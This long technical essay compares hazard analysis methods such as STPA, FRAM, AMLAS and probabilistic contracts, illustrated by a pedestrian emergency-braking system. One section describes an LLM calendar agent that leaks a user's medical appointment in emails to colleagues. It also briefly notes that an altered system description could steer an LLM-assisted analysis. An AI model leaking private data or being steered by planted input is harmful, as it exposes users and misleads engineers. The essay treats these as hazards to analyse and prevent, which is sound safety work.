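The first step is to identify losses and hazards. Here the losses are the injury or death of a pedestrian and of people in the car or the car behind. The two hazards, described earlier, are that the brakes are off when the car needs to brake immediately for a pedestrian (H-1) and that the car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear (H-2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system. "The detector misses a pedestrian" is a cause of H-1 rather than a hazard, and an analyst who started there could overlook the other causes. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because the hazard should define what unsafe means. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022), which applies STPA to an automatic emergency braking system, lists "unsafe headway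 distance" as a hazard. That distance would have to be specified in metres or seconds before anyone could test for it.

The second step is to draw the control structure. In the braking example, functions 4 to 6 form the braking controller, and functions 1 to 3, including the learned detector, supply its feedback.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | the car and the braking controller | pedals, steering, on/off switch | view of the road, feel of the car |
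| Braking controller | the brake unit | brake, release | confirmed pedestrian, car speed, pedal positions |
| Brake unit | the wheels | brake pressure | wheel speed |

The analyst then considers what each controller is responsible for and what it must know to do this. The driver has to take over when the camera is blind, but nothing in the last column shows the driver when this happens. STPA exposes this gap by comparing the driver's responsibilities with the driver's feedback, though FHA would probably reveal it too.

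The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The controller can cause the hazard by withholding a command, giving it, mistiming it, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Suppose the car slows by 7.5 metres per second every second on a dry road. From 15 metres per second, it needs 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car can travel another 15 metres, which takes one second, before it must start braking.

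| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car needs to brake immediately | H-1 |
| Given | The controller commands hard braking when the road ahead is clear | H-2 |
| Mistimed | The controller commands braking more than one second after a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The controller stops commanding braking while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian | H-1 |
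| Wrong duration | The controller continues to command hard braking after the pedestrian has left the road | H-2 |

The analyst turns each row into a requirement by reversing it. The third row, for example, becomes the requirement that the controller must command braking within one second in the situation described. The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's information about it. One requirement in the 2022 emergency braking analysis is that the system must brake when an object is approaching and the system "detects an imminent collision". A car that never detected the pedestrian would satisfy this requirement. The analysis treats correct detection as a separate matter that needs its own requirements. Without them, the most important failure of a learned detector would not violate any requirement.

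Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", but this applies only to the types, and the contexts are unlimited. An STPA analyst can cover the ball that rolls into the road by listing a withheld command to slow down, even though the system has no function for noticing balls. This is an advantage over working from a list of functions, although the analyst still has to think of that scenario.

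The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen, or why a correct command might have no effect. The controller may break down, follow a flawed procedure, receive a dangerous command from another controller, or have a wrong process model. The process model may be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller misinterprets correct feedback. Even if the controller acts correctly, the brake unit may not respond or the road may be too slippery. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to write complete scenarios rather than lists of single causes, because a list would hide combinations of causes and amount to little more than an FMEA.

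In the following scenario, no part fails. The designers want the driver to have the final say, so function 5 withdraws its braking request whenever the driver presses the brake pedal. The system starts full braking 18 metres from a pedestrian. After 0.4 seconds, the car has slowed to 12 metres per second and is 12.6 metres from the pedestrian, and it needs only another 9.6 metres to stop. The driver then notices the pedestrian and presses the pedal lightly, believing that the car is already braking as hard as it can. Function 5 withdraws its request, and the driver's light pressure slows the car by only 3 metres per second every second. At that rate the car would need 24 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres per hour.

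The detector found the pedestrian, the brakes responded correctly to every command, and function 5 did what its designers specified. The pedal position reached function 5 correctly and on time, so guide words such as "omission", "late" or "wrong value" would not apply to that flow. SHARD analysts also consider whether the intended behaviour is safe, and might have found the problem that way. STPA draws attention to the problem more directly, because its control structure shows two controllers acting on the same brakes, and the analyst has to consider what each assumes about the other. One solution is to continue automatic braking unless the driver brakes harder.

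STPA is less informative about the detector itself. Analysts can use it to establish how quickly the controller must receive information about a pedestrian, and to list a missed detection as a reason that information doesn't arrive. They can't use it to determine which pedestrians the network will miss or why.

### Applying STPA to learned systems

Learned components can also give the commands. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. STPA's steps correspond clearly to engineered components, but analysts must reinterpret them when a trained network decides what to do. For example, an analyst can't look for a flawed control procedure by reading the code, as they could with conventional software, because the network learned its procedure in training.

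In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested how much reinterpretation is necessary by applying STPA to three systems: a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each system, they chose three boundaries covering different stages of its development and use, and drew a control diagram for each boundary.

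The sepsis case shows what this can add to an analysis of the model alone. Developers in the Netherlands wanted a model that would alert doctors to an infection before they suspected it. Rismani and colleagues treated the team that prepared the training data as a controller, and its choice of data as a control action. One unsafe control action was to select clinical measurements that already contain information about doctors' suspicions. A model trained on these could perform well in tests and still alert doctors too late to be useful. The model would have worked as it was trained to, and the cause would be the team's choice of data, which no diagram of the finished software includes.

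The same case shows how a control structure depends on workplace rules. The alarm is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it becomes a command and the software moves above them in the diagram. The software is identical in both cases, but the hazards differ because a doctor who must follow a false alarm cannot correct it.

Many of the loss scenarios involved organisations. Teams that developed models often used data that another group had collected earlier, with no way to report problems to that group. In the storyboard case, a poor safety filter could result from an analyst having too little time to review a dataset before launch. The losses were also broader than those in traditional safety engineering, and included privacy, creativity and diversity. Rismani and colleagues found that they needed only a few adaptations to apply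 STPA's main concepts, and they turned these adaptations into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

Setting the boundary around the model itself is difficult because an STPA boundary should enclose things that somebody can control. Developers control the training data and the network's architecture, but they don't control what the network learns and sometimes don't understand it. DeepSTPA, an adaptation of STPA, extends the analysis to training and the layers of the network.

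The case studies are evidence that STPA is usable for learned systems, but not that it works better than other methods. One author carried out all three analyses, and the others reviewed them. Four graduate students tried a draft of the guideline. Nobody analysed the same systems with FHA or HAZOP, or checked the predicted hazards against later incidents.

### The calendar agent

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) went further and turned the results of an analysis into rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent, built on a large language model, that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email.

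The user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues about the new time and mentions the medical appointment as the reason. All three tools worked as intended, and there was no attacker. The leak came from the combination of tools, because one gave the agent private information and another sent the agent's message to other people.

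Doshi and colleagues first identify the people affected and what they value, then treat a violation of any of those values as a loss. A leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy. Late notice of a change is another, since the other participants value timely communication. Doshi and colleagues then consider which behaviour could lead to these losses and derive two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify the other participants when it changes an event.

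A language model might follow such requirements most of the time, but software cannot check them as written, because words like "essential" and "promptly" are too vague. Doshi and colleagues therefore convert each one into a precise specification:

| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| Keep private information out of notifications | The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. An email must exclude anything that is private from its recipient. |
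| Notify the other participants promptly | Immediately after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every participant. |

The first specification restricts where information can go, and the second restricts the order of actions. A program outside the agent would check each tool call before it happened. It would block some calls, require others, allow safe ones automatically, and ask the user about the rest.

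The two specifications can conflict. The agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so everything it writes afterwards could be based on a private event. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all emails once the agent has listed the events. This would keep the appointment private, but it would also block the notification that the second specification requires. A less restrictive option is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

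To check the rules, Doshi and colleagues built a model of the agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model contains the tools, the messages between them and labels that mark information as private. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not receive it. Alloy's analyser searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data in an email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

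This guarantee applies only to the model, and only to sequences within the length limit. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The rules also depend on correct labels, so if a calendar tool marked the medical appointment as public, the check would let it through. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only tools from trusted suppliers or require someone to certify the labels.

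The example's success is also better evidence for starting from losses and looking at combinations of tools than for the full STPA method. Doshi and colleagues' account goes from losses to behaviour to requirements, without a control diagram or a search through the four types of unsafe control action. They also restrict the approach to agents with a specific task, because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. Listing such an agent's functions for an FHA is similarly difficult.

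### Coupling and ordinary variation

Designers can partly control how much the parts of a system affect each other. In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects many others, leaving little time to intervene.

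Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept these two causes but not the conclusion, because designers can reduce both. In air traffic control, their example, designers divided the airspace into sectors that barely interact, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one to the next. Controllers also keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Designers can therefore bring a system closer to the conditions under which its parts can be studied separately. For example, if the braking system began to brake gently after the first detection, the car would have more time to recover from a missed frame, but it would also brake unnecessarily more often.

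Hollnagel's FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for couplings that emerge during everyday operation. The analyst lists what people and machines actually do, and describes each function by six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | For the function "track" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | what starts the function or what it transforms | detections |
| Output | what it produces | a confirmed pedestrian |
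| Precondition | what must be true before it can start | the detector is running |
| Resource | what it needs or uses up | processor time and memory |
| Control | what guides or regulates it | the rule of three detections in a row |
| Time | limits on when it happens or how long it takes | a new image every 0.1 seconds |

In FRAM, two functions are coupled when the output of one is an input, precondition, resource, control or time aspect of the other. FRAM's aspects resemble the inputs, outputs, controls and mechanisms on Ross's diagrams, but FRAM adds time and preconditions, which data-flow diagrams omit. Unlike a control structure, a FRAM model has no levels that represent control.

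The analyst then considers how each output normally varies, for instance by being early, late or imprecise, and how these variations might combine. Variations that are harmless separately can reinforce one another until the system gets into a dangerous state. Hollnagel called this *resonance*, a term borrowed from physics, where small pushes at the right moments can build up into a large swing.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres in front of the car. On a dry day, the car travels up to 4.5 metres before the system confirms the pedestrian and another 15 metres while braking, a total of 19.5 metres. Rain can add to this in three ways. Reflections give the detector more objects to process, so its results arrive 0.25 seconds late, which adds 3.75 metres. The detector misses the pedestrian in the third frame, so the count restarts, which adds 4.5 metres. The wet road lengthens the braking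 distance by 3.75 metres. The car still stops within 28 metres if any two of these happen, but with all three it needs 31.5 metres and hits the pedestrian.

An analyst who checked the variations one or two at a time would find nothing wrong. An engineer could find the problem without FRAM by adding up the distances, but would first have to realise that the three variations are likely to occur together. FRAM prompts analysts to consider whether variations are likely to coincide, but it doesn't provide a probability for the combination, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of functions.

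FRAM also suits the driver in the braking example better than the detector. Hollnagel developed it largely to understand how people adjust their work to changing conditions, and an experienced driver can describe how they adapt to rain. The detector's performance also varies, but it can't provide such a description, so the developers have to measure the variation. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) criticises Hollnagel's broader theory, Safety-II, which holds that engineers should study how work normally succeeds as well as how it fails.

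### Control diagrams are simplifications too

Critics can use Leveson's argument against her own method, STPA. An STPA analyst also chooses a boundary, decides which controllers to include and reduces the relationships between them to arrows. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge this and define a system as an abstraction "conceived by the viewer".

Thomas answers the complaint that control structures are too simple by comparing two versions of a short sorting program. One is in Java and easy to read, while the other is in assembly language and several times as long. Nobody would understand the program better by studying the longer version. This is a fair defence of abstraction, but the comparison is too favourable to STPA. A compiler translates Java into machine instructions by fixed rules, so the short version reliably corresponds to what the computer does, whereas a control structure has no such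 guarantee of corresponding to the car it represents.

A second defence is that mistakes in the diagram rarely matter. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, they will not consider it in the third step, but they will consider missing or late feedback in the fourth and should find the same scenarios. This is convincing for mislabelled arrows but not for missing ones, such as the arrow for the ball in the road if nobody thought of it.

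Some omissions come from the notation. A control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as which parts are close together or how a fire would spread. If a heating vent next to the camera fogged the lens, an STPA analyst might list a blind camera as a cause of missing feedback, but nothing in the diagram would point to the vent. For this reason, the aviation procedures include a separate analysis of equipment installed close together. Rismani and colleagues add that commands and feedback poorly describe some human relationships, such as making a decision jointly, and that the analyst's own values affect the result.

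STPA also depends heavily on the people who carry it out. Thomas warns that a short tutorial is not enough and that leading an analysis takes years of experience. Leveson and Thomas maintain that STPA finds more than older methods and costs much less, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as labour-intensive and identifies cost as the main obstacle to its wider use. The paper uses a language model to assist with the analysis, then applies STPA to that assistant. The hazards it found included a report being emailed before anyone had resolved its errors, and an altered system description steering the analysis. An engineer who uses such a tool to analyse the braking system therefore has to consider the hazards of a second learned component.

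## The case for giving the learned component a safety requirement and leaving it whole

FHA and STPA can establish what the car needs from the pedestrian detector, but neither can predict which pedestrians the network will miss. Some safety engineers conclude that decomposition should stop at the learned component's boundary. They turn each system hazard into a requirement on the component's outputs, then use data and tests to check whether the component meets it.

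The requirement depends on the car's speed, the brakes and the tracker, so it remains valid when developers replace one network with another. Leaving the network whole also means that the engineer doesn't have to divide the requirement among its millions of parameters. An engineer can divide a limit on missed pedestrians between the detector and the tracker because each has a specified job. Individual parameters don't, so there is no obvious basis for dividing the detector's share further.

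### From a system hazard to test evidence

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide this work into six stages, which would apply to the braking example as follows:

| Stage | What the developers do | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | give the component its share of the system's safety requirements | find pedestrians in the car's path early enough to stop |
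| 2. Requirements | restate these as quantities they can measure | place the lower edge of each box within 5 pixels of the feet |
| 3. Data | specify, collect and check images | photograph pedestrians from the height of the car's own camera, in every kind of light the car will meet |
| 4. Learning | train several models and choose one | record why they chose a particular confidence threshold |
| 5. Verification | have independent testers try the model on unseen data | include low sun and half-hidden pedestrians |
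| 6. Deployment | install the model, test the whole system and monitor their assumptions | return control to the driver when the light is too poor |

The procedure starts from system requirements that somebody else has derived, for instance with an FHA, and the safety argument for the component lists their correctness as an assumption. At the first stage it doesn't matter how the component works. In one example from the guidance, a detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. A conventional program would have to meet the same requirement. Engineers can set a less demanding requirement for the detector if a radar or an attentive driver would catch its mistakes.

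In the second stage, "correct position" might become "within 5 pixels", and "identify" might become an accuracy of at least 0.93. Other requirements extend this performance to different lighting and poses. The numbers should reflect the consequences of each error, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

Translating metres into pixels takes care because the same pixel error causes a larger distance error when the pedestrian is farther away. With the camera in the braking example, the feet of a pedestrian 15 metres away appear 80 pixels below the horizon. If the box ends 5 pixels too high, function 4 calculates a distance of 1,200 / 75 = 16 metres, an error of 1 metre. The same 5 pixels cause an error of 4.3 metres for a pedestrian 30 metres away and 20 metres for one 60 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to validate the translated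 requirements through expert review or by simulating a system whose component meets them. Either method could reveal that a single pixel limit is too loose for distant pedestrians.

The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For a network that recognises 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already give 16,856 combinations. Most datasets will have gaps, so developers have to identify them and explain why they are acceptable. The guidance's example for balance is a model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men.

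The testers look for realistic conditions in which the model fails. They hide their images from the developers, who might otherwise correct the model's errors on those images without fixing the wider weakness. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests, but it often concerns the wrong property. For example, a proof that the network's answer stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does little to show whether the network works in rain.

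AMLAS was untested when Hawkins and colleagues published it. Borg and colleagues have since followed it for their pedestrian emergency brake, a process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Their work shows that developers can complete the procedure, but not that it makes the car safer than another procedure would.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, concede that AMLAS offers only high-level guidance on how to write the requirements. They worked through the details for a system that keeps a car centred in its lane at 31 metres per second. The car must leave the safe part of the road less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derived a limit for the perception system: its estimate of the car's position in the lane may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. The learned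 lane detector then needs an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall (the share of real lane markings it detects) above 0.910, and a precision (the share of its detections that are real) above 0.995.

The last step is the least convincing. Errors often persist from one frame to the next, and when Shahbeigi and colleagues allowed for this, they calculated a required accuracy of 0.973. They then settled on 0.889, citing other safeguards and validation results, and left the full derivation to a later paper. They state where every number comes from, which makes it easy to find the step that needs more support, but they have not yet shown that 0.889 is enough.

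### Examples in place of a specification

Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a perception system to do and the requirements they can write down. Because of this gap, function 2.2 has training examples instead of a mini-specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these examples are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. A network can also fit them by using irrelevant features. One that distinguished bears from dogs relied on the snow behind the bears.

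A requirement on outputs can be written without defining a pedestrian in pixels. People label the pedestrians in a set of images, and the detector's output has to agree with their labels. But somebody must still decide whether "visible pedestrian" includes a person on a skateboard, a child with only one arm showing from behind a van, or a cyclist who has just dismounted. Two teams with different labelling rules could test the same detector against the same written requirement and disagree about whether it passes.

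The National Academies recommend dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, so that training can't sacrifice rare cases to improve common ones. Each learned component should also report its confidence as a probability that matches how often it is right. A novelty detector should raise an alarm when an input is unlike the training data, and another should detect when the system has left the conditions it was designed for. A separate team should collect the test data.

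These extra detectors are usually learned components too, and they make their own errors. Developers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they have thought of, so they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the car will meet. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. Their recommendations are therefore partly a research programme, and a manufacturer could not yet meet all of them.

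### What standards and regulators ask for

For cars, the relevant specification is ISO/PAS 8800. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a stop-sign detector. Safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. From that limit, the frame rate, the braking distance and the rest of the software, they derive a requirement that the detector find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and allow an error of at most 1.2 metres in the reported position.

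Developers use one score, the mean average precision, to combine recall, precision and how well the boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must understand how the three measures combine, since a good result on one could offset a poor result on another.

The specification also requires the detector's developers to report back to the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle if the detector meets its requirements in only some conditions. The developers must also analyse how gaps in the data could make the detector unsafe, and test it both alone and in the complete system. Each team therefore depends on the other's findings, despite the boundary around the learned component.

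In the stop-sign example, the original limit counts missed signs but the detector's requirement counts frames, which is a more serious weakness than the combined score. A detector that finds 19 of every 20 stop signs in every frame, and the other in none, can meet the 95% requirement while the car drives past the sign it missed.

Aviation regulators have not yet settled their rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that engineers may be unable to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by passing requirements down from the aircraft to its parts, as they do for conventional systems. It expects evidence that the system works safely within a declared range of conditions. This evidence includes robustness tests, controls on how data are selected and labelled, monitoring in service, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

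EASA published its first proposal for detailed requirements in November 2025, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, which may need little or no human intervention.

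A joint engineering standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the first issue will cover only components that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure is no worse than major. Under that limit, a learned component could not be solely responsible for slowing an aircraft after landing, because an unexpected failure of that function is catastrophic. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

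Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) considers low-level requirements and their verification the main difference between AI and conventional software. It cannot yet prescribe a solution that lacks architectural mitigation, a surrounding design that limits the harm a wrong output can do. In the braking example, this could be a radar that can trigger the brakes on its own. On this view, the learned component needs a requirement at its boundary, but engineers should not rely on the component to meet it.

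### Contracts between parts

Engineers can state requirements at a boundary more precisely as a *contract*, written (A, G). A is what a part assumes about its inputs, and G is what it guarantees about its outputs. The part satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. If A is false, the part may do anything without breaking the contract, so a detector that assumes daylight promises nothing at night. Two parts connect safely if the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumption:

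G₁ ⇒ A₂

This test exposes the earlier mismatch between the detector and tracker, because a guarantee of detections in 60% of frames doesn't imply three in a row.

A stronger guarantee, that the detector misses a visible pedestrian in at most two of any ten successive frames, would solve the problem. Two misses divide the eight detections into at most three groups, so at least one group contains the three in a row that the tracker needs. With three misses, the seven detections could fall into groups of two, two, two and one, and the tracker might not confirm the pedestrian in those ten frames. An engineer can derive the limit of two misses from the tracker alone, without examining the network.

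In *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015), Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, from Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Boeing, applied contracts to a conventional system. They divided the wheel brakes into a control system and a physical system, then divided these into computers, valves and the brakes on individual wheels. They used formal verification to check the decomposition and then the behaviour of the parts. They also added faults to the models, generated fault trees and compared five designs.

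Functional decomposition suits wheel brakes because engineers can describe the parts completely enough to reason about them. Bozzano and colleagues modelled components such as pumps, valves and sensors as finite-state machines and specified how each could fail. This is feasible for a shutoff valve, which has few states that matter. But a pedestrian detector takes in an image with millions of pixel values, and no engineer can list the ways it might fail.

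### Guarantees that hold most of the time

Developers usually measure a detector on a sample of images, so the most they can establish is a probabilistic contract. If D is the distribution from which the sample came, the contract has this form:

P(A ⇒ G) ≥ 1 − ε, for inputs drawn from D

Contracts that let a component fail with probability up to ε are less reliable to chain than ordinary ones. If the detector breaks its guarantee with probability ε₁ and the tracker with probability ε₂, the probability that at least one fails is at most ε₁ + ε₂, but only if engineers measured both under the conditions in which they will work together. A tracker tested on hand-labelled boxes may behave differently when given the detector's boxes.

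The rest of the system can also change D. Suppose the developers collect test images from a car that is cruising with its camera level in 95% of them and braking with its camera dipped in the other 5%. The detector misses pedestrians in 8% of the level images and 48% of the dipped ones, so its overall miss rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 48% = 10%. While the car is braking, every image is dipped and the miss rate is 48%. The braking controller has moved the detector into conditions that were rare in the test, so the detector performs worse even though it has not changed and the test result was correct.

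A general bound doesn't help much here. If no situation is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. Dipped images have become 20 times as common, and 20 × 10% is 200%, so the bound doesn't rule out any failure rate. Drivers can also change the distribution. If they watch the road less because they trust the system, the detector may have to detect more pedestrians at short range.

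Researchers have responded by analysing the detector together with the controller and the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes *perception contracts*, which replace the network with a simpler description. For each true state in some part of the environment, the contract gives a set that includes every output the network might produce. If the system stays safe for every output in these sets, it will be safe with the real network wherever the contract holds.

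A simple perception contract for the braking example could require the lower edge of the box to be within 5 pixels of the pedestrian's feet. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the calculated distance is 16 metres or less. When the pedestrian is really 15 metres away, the feet are 80 pixels below the horizon, so the lower edge of the box is between 75 and 85 pixels below the horizon. The calculated distance is then between 14.1 and 16 metres, so the controller always brakes in time if we ignore delays and the gap between frames. The proof uses the camera's geometry and the braking distance but not the network's internal workings. It also assumes that there is a box, so the contract would have to limit missed detections separately.

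*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The algorithm narrows the conditions under which a contract applies until the safety requirement holds, and it can identify conditions that might violate the requirement, such as a sun low on the horizon. A list of these conditions is more useful than an average accuracy because engineers can use it to see when they need another safeguard. However, the list cannot include a condition that never appeared in the data.

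Another approach keeps the probabilities but measures them separately for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates the probability of each output in every system state, separately for each environment. It then combines these estimates with models of the controller and vehicle to calculate the chance of reaching an error state. If "camera dipped" were one of the conditions, the calculation would use the 48% miss rate during braking. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use probability ranges instead of single estimates so that the model is provably conservative. They tested the method on automatic braking in a driving simulator, with a standard object detector, YOLO11.

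### Two detectors with the same recall

Even with the right distribution, recall measured frame by frame can be misleading. Suppose two detectors each find a visible pedestrian in 90% of frames. The first detector's misses are independent from frame to frame. The second misses one pedestrian in ten completely and finds the other nine in every frame. If all pedestrians are visible for equally long, a test that counts frames cannot distinguish the two detectors.

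For scattered misses, let p be the chance of a detection in each frame. The tracker needs 1/p frames on average to get its first detection. Each further detection takes one more frame, but a miss resets the count, so the new average is the previous one plus 1, divided by p. With p = 0.9, the averages for one, two and three detections in a row are 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72 frames. The general formula for three is:

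(1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³)

At 1.5 metres per frame, the car travels about 5.6 metres before confirmation if the pedestrian appears just after a frame, compared with 4.5 metres with a perfect detector. When recall falls to 52% during braking, the same formula gives nearly 13 frames before confirmation.

The detector with clustered misses takes only three frames to confirm nine pedestrians out of ten, so it is faster for everyone it recognises. For the tenth, the car never brakes. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the system has one second, or ten frames, to confirm them:

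| | Scattered misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall per frame | 90% | 90% |
| Average time to confirmation | 3.7 frames | 3 frames for nine pedestrians in ten, never for the tenth |
| Pedestrians not confirmed within ten frames | about 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest accepting whatever the detector reports in most of several successive frames. This smoothing helps mainly with scattered misses. If a detector has 80% recall and its misses are independent, it will find a pedestrian in the majority of five frames about 94% of the time. If it always detects four pedestrians in five and never detects the fifth, the figure stays at 80% however many frames the system considers. Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, since a pedestrian's clothing and the position of the sun change little in a tenth of a second.

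The probabilistic models have a related weakness. If a model draws a new output for every frame based on the pedestrian's distance and the weather, even a pedestrian the learned component cannot recognise has a new chance of being detected in each frame. The analyst could add clothing or posture to the model, but would first have to know that it matters.

### A requirement for each encounter

Engineers can avoid the assumption of independence by counting encounters instead of frames. For example, they could require that when a pedestrian steps out at least 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the detector and tracker confirm the pedestrian within one second in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters. Both detectors fail this requirement, and the one with clustered misses fails it by far more. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts,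 defines probabilistic contracts in this way. A contract applies to the complete record of a run, and its probability is the share of runs that satisfy it, weighted by each run's likelihood.

The new requirement also reveals the interface hazard between the detector and tracker, because it applies to both together. For the same reason, the requirement is harder to use when the two components come from different suppliers. The manufacturer could instead require the detector to miss at most two of the ten frames in nearly every encounter, which guarantees three detections in a row. But this rule is stricter than necessary, because the detector with scattered misses would break it in 7% of encounters, while the tracker would fail to confirm the pedestrian in only 0.5%.

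Testing also requires more data, because ten frames of the same pedestrian now count as one observation instead of ten. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure. Braking on a clear road involves no encounter to count, so it would need a separate requirement, such as a limit per thousand kilometres.

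A limit on failures per encounter also allows the detector's misses to be concentrated in one group of pedestrians. Suppose one encounter in 20,000 involves a person in a wheelchair, and the detector never recognises wheelchair users. These misses use only half of the permitted one failure in 10,000 encounters, so the system can meet its limit even though it will never brake for anyone in a wheelchair.

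The manufacturer could set a separate limit for each group, much as the National Academies propose a separate accuracy target for each scenario. Shahbeigi and colleagues organise the operating conditions as a tree, and add a branch when they discover another condition that affects the network. Either approach works for wheelchair users once somebody has listed them as a group, but not for a group nobody has thought of.

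Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish systematic failures from random ones. If a network always fails on a particular input, developers must eliminate that failure instead of including it in an acceptable failure rate. A requirement on outputs gives them grounds to reject a detector that misses wheelchair users, but they can't tell from it whether the cause is too few wheelchairs in the training images, inconsistent labels, or something else the network learned to rely on.

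## The case for extending the analysis into training and network layers

A detector may miss wheelchair users for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. Some safety engineers therefore extend the analysis past the learned component's boundary, to the network's own layers and to the activities that produce the network, such as collecting images, labelling them and training.

One argument for extending the analysis into training is that test data can share the faults of the training data. Suppose kerbs hide many pedestrians' feet, and the labelling rules require each box to end at the lowest visible point. The labelled boxes then end too high, the network learns to reproduce them, and function 4 overestimates the distance. If the labellers followed the same rules for the test images, the detector's boxes match the labels and the test shows no error. An analyst who studied the labelling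 process could find this mistake while the rules were still a draft.

### HAZOP at three levels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to both training and network layers in a method called HILLS. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks itself there. The vehicle's camera sends images to a trained object detector, and other software uses the detections to locate the dock and plan a path.

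HILLS has a system level, a machine-learning lifecycle level and an inner-network level. Analysts move down a level when they run out of remedies at the current one. At the system level, for example, they can list misclassification as a cause of a crash, but some ways to prevent misclassification depend on how developers trained and built the detector, which the system level does not represent.

The analysts apply guide words to *nodes*, each of which stands for a function or activity. The underwater vehicle has eleven nodes. The system level contains the user, the hardware and data transmission. The lifecycle level contains data collection, labelling, preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, deployment and localisation. (A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose rather than one learned in training, such as the number of layers.) The inner level contains feature extraction and object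 detection. Localisation seems misplaced at the lifecycle level, because the vehicle does it at sea and the analysts list a broken sensor as one cause of its failure.

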